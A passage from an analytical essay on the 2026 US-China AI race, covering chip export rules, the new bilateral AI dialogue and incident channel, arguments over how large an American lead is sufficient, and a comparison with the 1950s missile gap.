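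K3 also complicated the case for a crackdown on distillation. In the podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan says a gap this narrow makes it harder to argue that Chinese companies keep up by distillation alone (Chan, 2026). If he is right, officials should expect less from measures against distillation after K3 than before it.

K3 may also have influenced the November rule on rented computing power. According to the bureau's press release, the Treasury, which Bessent runs, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over it. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had used restricted chips.

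There are other explanations for the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions that Congress would scrutinise the administration's record, and Huang's scandal at Nvidia broke in the same weeks. According to the National Law Review, the bureau now says that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has broken its rules since 2023, which would mean K3 can't have caused the ban, although in 2025 the bureau had said it would not enforce some restrictions on such services.

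### The US–China AI dialogue

The White House announced the dialogue on the night of 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington. The two governments agreed to meet by November to discuss the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that neither side has explained which incidents would count or what it would have to report. Berkowitz reads the agreement as an admission that China is serious competition, which is the strongest argument that the shrinking gap contributed to the agreement.

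Bessent, who negotiated the channel, does not seem to have thought the gap was small. In June he said that China was "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, and he sounded just as confident in September. In a speech on 10 November he defended the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had used the lead to argue against adding guardrails, saying in September that he was reluctant to do so because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

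US-China talks on AI also predate the 2026 estimates. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new talks grew out of trade diplomacy. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed AI during economic consultations just before the September summit. The Trump-Xi meetings in May and September also produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

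The July attack on Hugging Face probably did more than any estimate to advance the incident channel, because it showed how such a channel might be used.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington filed the rule on rented chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, while his foreign and commerce ministries objected to the chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trade bargaining therefore explains the talks better than it explains the chip rule, since a government that wanted only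 a smooth summit would have filed the rule afterward.

The channel may turn out to be of little use. In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from the Chinese policy consultancy Trivium China, its head of technology research, Kendra Schaefer, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she also expects it to withhold information after a major AI accident. Her prediction rests on one case, but it concerns the situation the channel is meant for.

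### Nobody names a sufficient lead

Qian argues that the estimates have so little effect because nobody in Washington has decided how large a lead would be enough, and the implicit answer is that a larger one is always better. Without a threshold, no estimate can show that the lead is large enough to change course. American officials did once have a rough threshold, at least for chips. Export policy aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead until September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that approach and called for "as large of a lead as possible".

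According to Qian, people judge the race by several supposed Chinese advantages. Some are inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and others come from its use, such as commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and wide adoption. Qian thinks the underlying problem is anxiety about losing, which leads people to mistake ambitions for achievements and to generalize from a few examples.

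On talent, Moonshot's chief executive is a well-known returnee from the United States, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. On data, Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so developers in both countries start from much the same text, most of it Western.

Qian adds that raw data matters less as companies move computing power to post-training. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and projects 55 per cent by late 2026. The shift weakens the worry about Chinese surveillance data but strengthens the worry about distillation, which probably helps most in post-training.

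The five cases support Qian's point about the missing threshold. None of the decisions specified how many months of lead would be sufficient, and the closest is the cap on H200 shipments, which limits the number of chips. The cases give less support to the claim about talent, electricity and data. Electricity did influence the AI Action Plan, which contrasts stagnant American energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid, but officials defended the other four decisions mainly by citing military risk, theft, trade or accidents. Anxiety also doesn't explain the H200 decision, since a government driven by fear of losing would be unlikely to have allowed the sale of a better chip to China.

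The best reply to Qian is that some of these other advantages matter over a longer period than the lag. *America and China*, an essay on electricity and engineering in The Freedom Frequency, accepts that the United States leads by six to nine months and has roughly seven times as much computing power. But it points out that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, and argues that China would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip shortage. Qian says only that such advantages won't matter during the period in which American companies might slow down, so both could be right.

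Adoption can also be a lead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford defines a lead as the tasks a skilled user can do with one country's models but not the other's. By that definition, China leads for anyone who needs to run a strong model on their own computers without the developer's permission. People can read the benchmarks correctly and still worry about this lead.

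Few people say how large a lead would be enough, but a figure can be derived. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, which would require a lead of 12 to 24 months if Chinese companies kept their pace without copying American ones. Anthropic hopes for a lead of that size in 2028. Nobody knows whether two years would be enough, which is a fair reason for not naming a number.

### The missile gap

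The United States has misjudged a rival's technology before. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a committee of outside experts warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles could soon threaten American bombers on the ground. Over the following year, intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. Congress voted money for missiles that Eisenhower had not requested, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, using satellite photographs of the launch sites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably about four.

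The high estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s were forecasts of what Soviet factories could build if Moscow chose to. Projections of the AI gap have the same weakness. Interests affected the estimates then as well. The US Air Force, which wanted more long-range missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by boasting about his missiles, much as developers now choose which benchmark results to publish.

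Kennedy also continued his missile build-up after its justification was gone. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles the next month. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Sacks similarly did not soften his view of regulation when his estimate of the American lead grew.

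The parallel is weaker here because the errors ran in opposite directions. The missile gap made a weak Soviet Union look dominant, whereas the best-known AI estimates before R1 made China look further behind than it was. Nearly all estimates since then have put the United States ahead, and they differ by months rather than by a factor of a hundred.

The largest difference from the missile gap is outside testing. Eisenhower had secret U-2 photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he could not publish them, and the planes had not covered the whole Soviet Union. Outsiders could test Kimi K3 from its first day, and official results on its hacking ability followed within a week. Only people who ignore such tests can therefore keep believing an exaggerated claim about a released Chinese model.

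Public tests settle arguments less completely than the satellites did, though. Both sides of the American debate could accept the satellite count of launchers, but tests of K3 left analysts months apart on its lag. Nobody outside the companies can test unreleased models, and nobody has counted the smuggled chips. These two unknowns matter most for how soon China could overtake the US, and on them analysts in 2026 are closer to where they were in 1958, before the launchers were counted, than in 1961.
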